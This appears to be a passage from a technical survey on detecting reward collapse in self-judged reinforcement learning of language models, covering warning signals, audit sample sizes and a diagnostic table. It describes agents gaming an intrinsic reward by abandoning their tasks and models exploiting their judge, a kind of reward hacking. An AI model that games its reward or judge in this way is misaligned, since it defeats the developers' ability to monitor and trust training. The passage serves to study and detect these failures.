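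The measured lead times come from agents that act over many steps and don't judge themselves. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents with an extra reward, scored by a program, for predicting what they would observe next. The agents learnt to make their surroundings predictable and stopped completing their tasks. Wang reasoned that the danger lies in how much this reward varies within a group, because GRPO magnifies small differences, and derived a warning rule from this. In a held-out test, the rule flagged all three collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

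*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that an agent's number of turns per task changed about 15 steps before its reward collapsed. It suggests saving a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. Answer length might serve a similar purpose for a model that answers in one turn, but the threshold and lead time may be different.

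### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. measure collapse with the Model Collapse Step, the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward they would get if graded against the true answer. When 398 wins the vote with five of eight answers, only the rollout ending in 418 gets the right reward, so reward accuracy is one eighth.

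In a comparison of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The time of collapse was more closely related to this gain than a measure based on pass@k was. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps and 1.19 billion tokens in total. Full training took 6.66 billion tokens, 5.6 times as many. Three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the relationship may reflect a difference between these two groups.

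He and colleagues state that the measure needs no ground truth. The training rewards can be computed without it, but the measure can't, because their formula for reward accuracy compares every reward with the true answer. Without true answers, a developer could run the training but couldn't tell when it crossed the threshold. A labelled sample would be enough for an estimate. The sameness measure $S$ might work without labels, but this is untested.

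They also describe the Model Collapse Step as robust on multiple-choice problems, but its 1% threshold doesn't work for such problems. If a model answers A to every four-option question and the correct letters are evenly spread, 25% of its rewards are right, so its reward accuracy would never fall below 1% even after complete collapse. The measure also can't protect a run in progress, because accuracy is already gone when reward accuracy reaches 1%. It is useful for choosing a model before the run starts.

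Ding tried to predict collapse without running any self-judged training, using how strongly an update on one problem changes the initial network's answers to others. For small Transformers, the prediction was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, and most errors were missed collapses. In one setting where the theory allowed almost no growth in the shared shift, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

### How many labelled problems an audit needs

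Suppose a developer tests each checkpoint on 400 labelled problems, drawn afresh each time, with one answer per problem. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{400}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}=0.035$$

The fall of 0.10 is about 2.9 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. With 100 problems, the standard error doubles to 0.07, so the same fall is 1.4 standard errors. The measured fall would have to be 0.14 to reach 2 standard errors.

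An alarm set at 2 standard errors will miss about half of true falls of that size, because the measured fall will be smaller than the true one about half the time. For the alarm to catch a fall about 80% of the time, the true fall has to be roughly 2.8 standard errors, which is 10 points with 400 problems and 20 points with 100. False alarms also accumulate, so over 20 independent comparisons with no real change, the alarm would go off at least once about 37% of the time.

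Using the same problems at every checkpoint makes the test more sensitive, because differences in difficulty cancel. Suppose that, of 100 problems, 15 change from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The net fall is again 10 points, but the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{15+5-(15-5)^2/100}}{100}\approx0.044$$

so the fall is now 2.3 standard errors. Sampling several answers per problem also reduces the noise. The labelled problems must stay out of training, or the model may learn them individually.

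Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used it to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on other test sets was still close to its peak then. This works because accuracy on those sets peaked at nearly the same step, which may not happen in a loop that trains on very different tasks.

### Reading the signals together

| Pattern | Likely failure | First response |
|---|---|---|
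| Gap widens and one answer spreads across prompts | Collapse onto a common answer | Return to an earlier checkpoint and take labels from the starting model |
| Gap widens or kappa falls, but answers still differ across prompts | Exploitation of the judge | Read the highest-scoring answers and add checked rewards |
| Single-answer accuracy rises but pass@k falls | Loss of variety | Stop earlier or reward novelty |
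| Problems move repeatedly between solved and unsolved | Cycling | Replay old problems or freeze the proposer |
| Ties increase while accuracy stays flat | Loss of signal | Use finer marks or problems of more suitable difficulty |

A tie rate near 100% can also mean that the model has mastered its problems, in which case labelled accuracy will be high and the gap small. Ding's balanced network would fall into the second row even though it had no written judge to exploit, so the table can help readers decide where to look but can't establish the cause.

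The judge can corrupt any of these signals that depend on its scores. Average reward and tie rate always depend on them, and the gap, pass@k and the checkpoint table do if the training judge decides which answers are correct. If that judge begins to pass everything, the gap shrinks to 0 and pass@k reaches 100%, as they would in a perfect run. A frozen copy used in its place keeps the judge's original flaws, and a related model may share them. Counts of distinct answers and the KL divergence don't use the judge's scores, but they don't measure correctness either. At least the audit set therefore needs answers from people, a program or an existing key.
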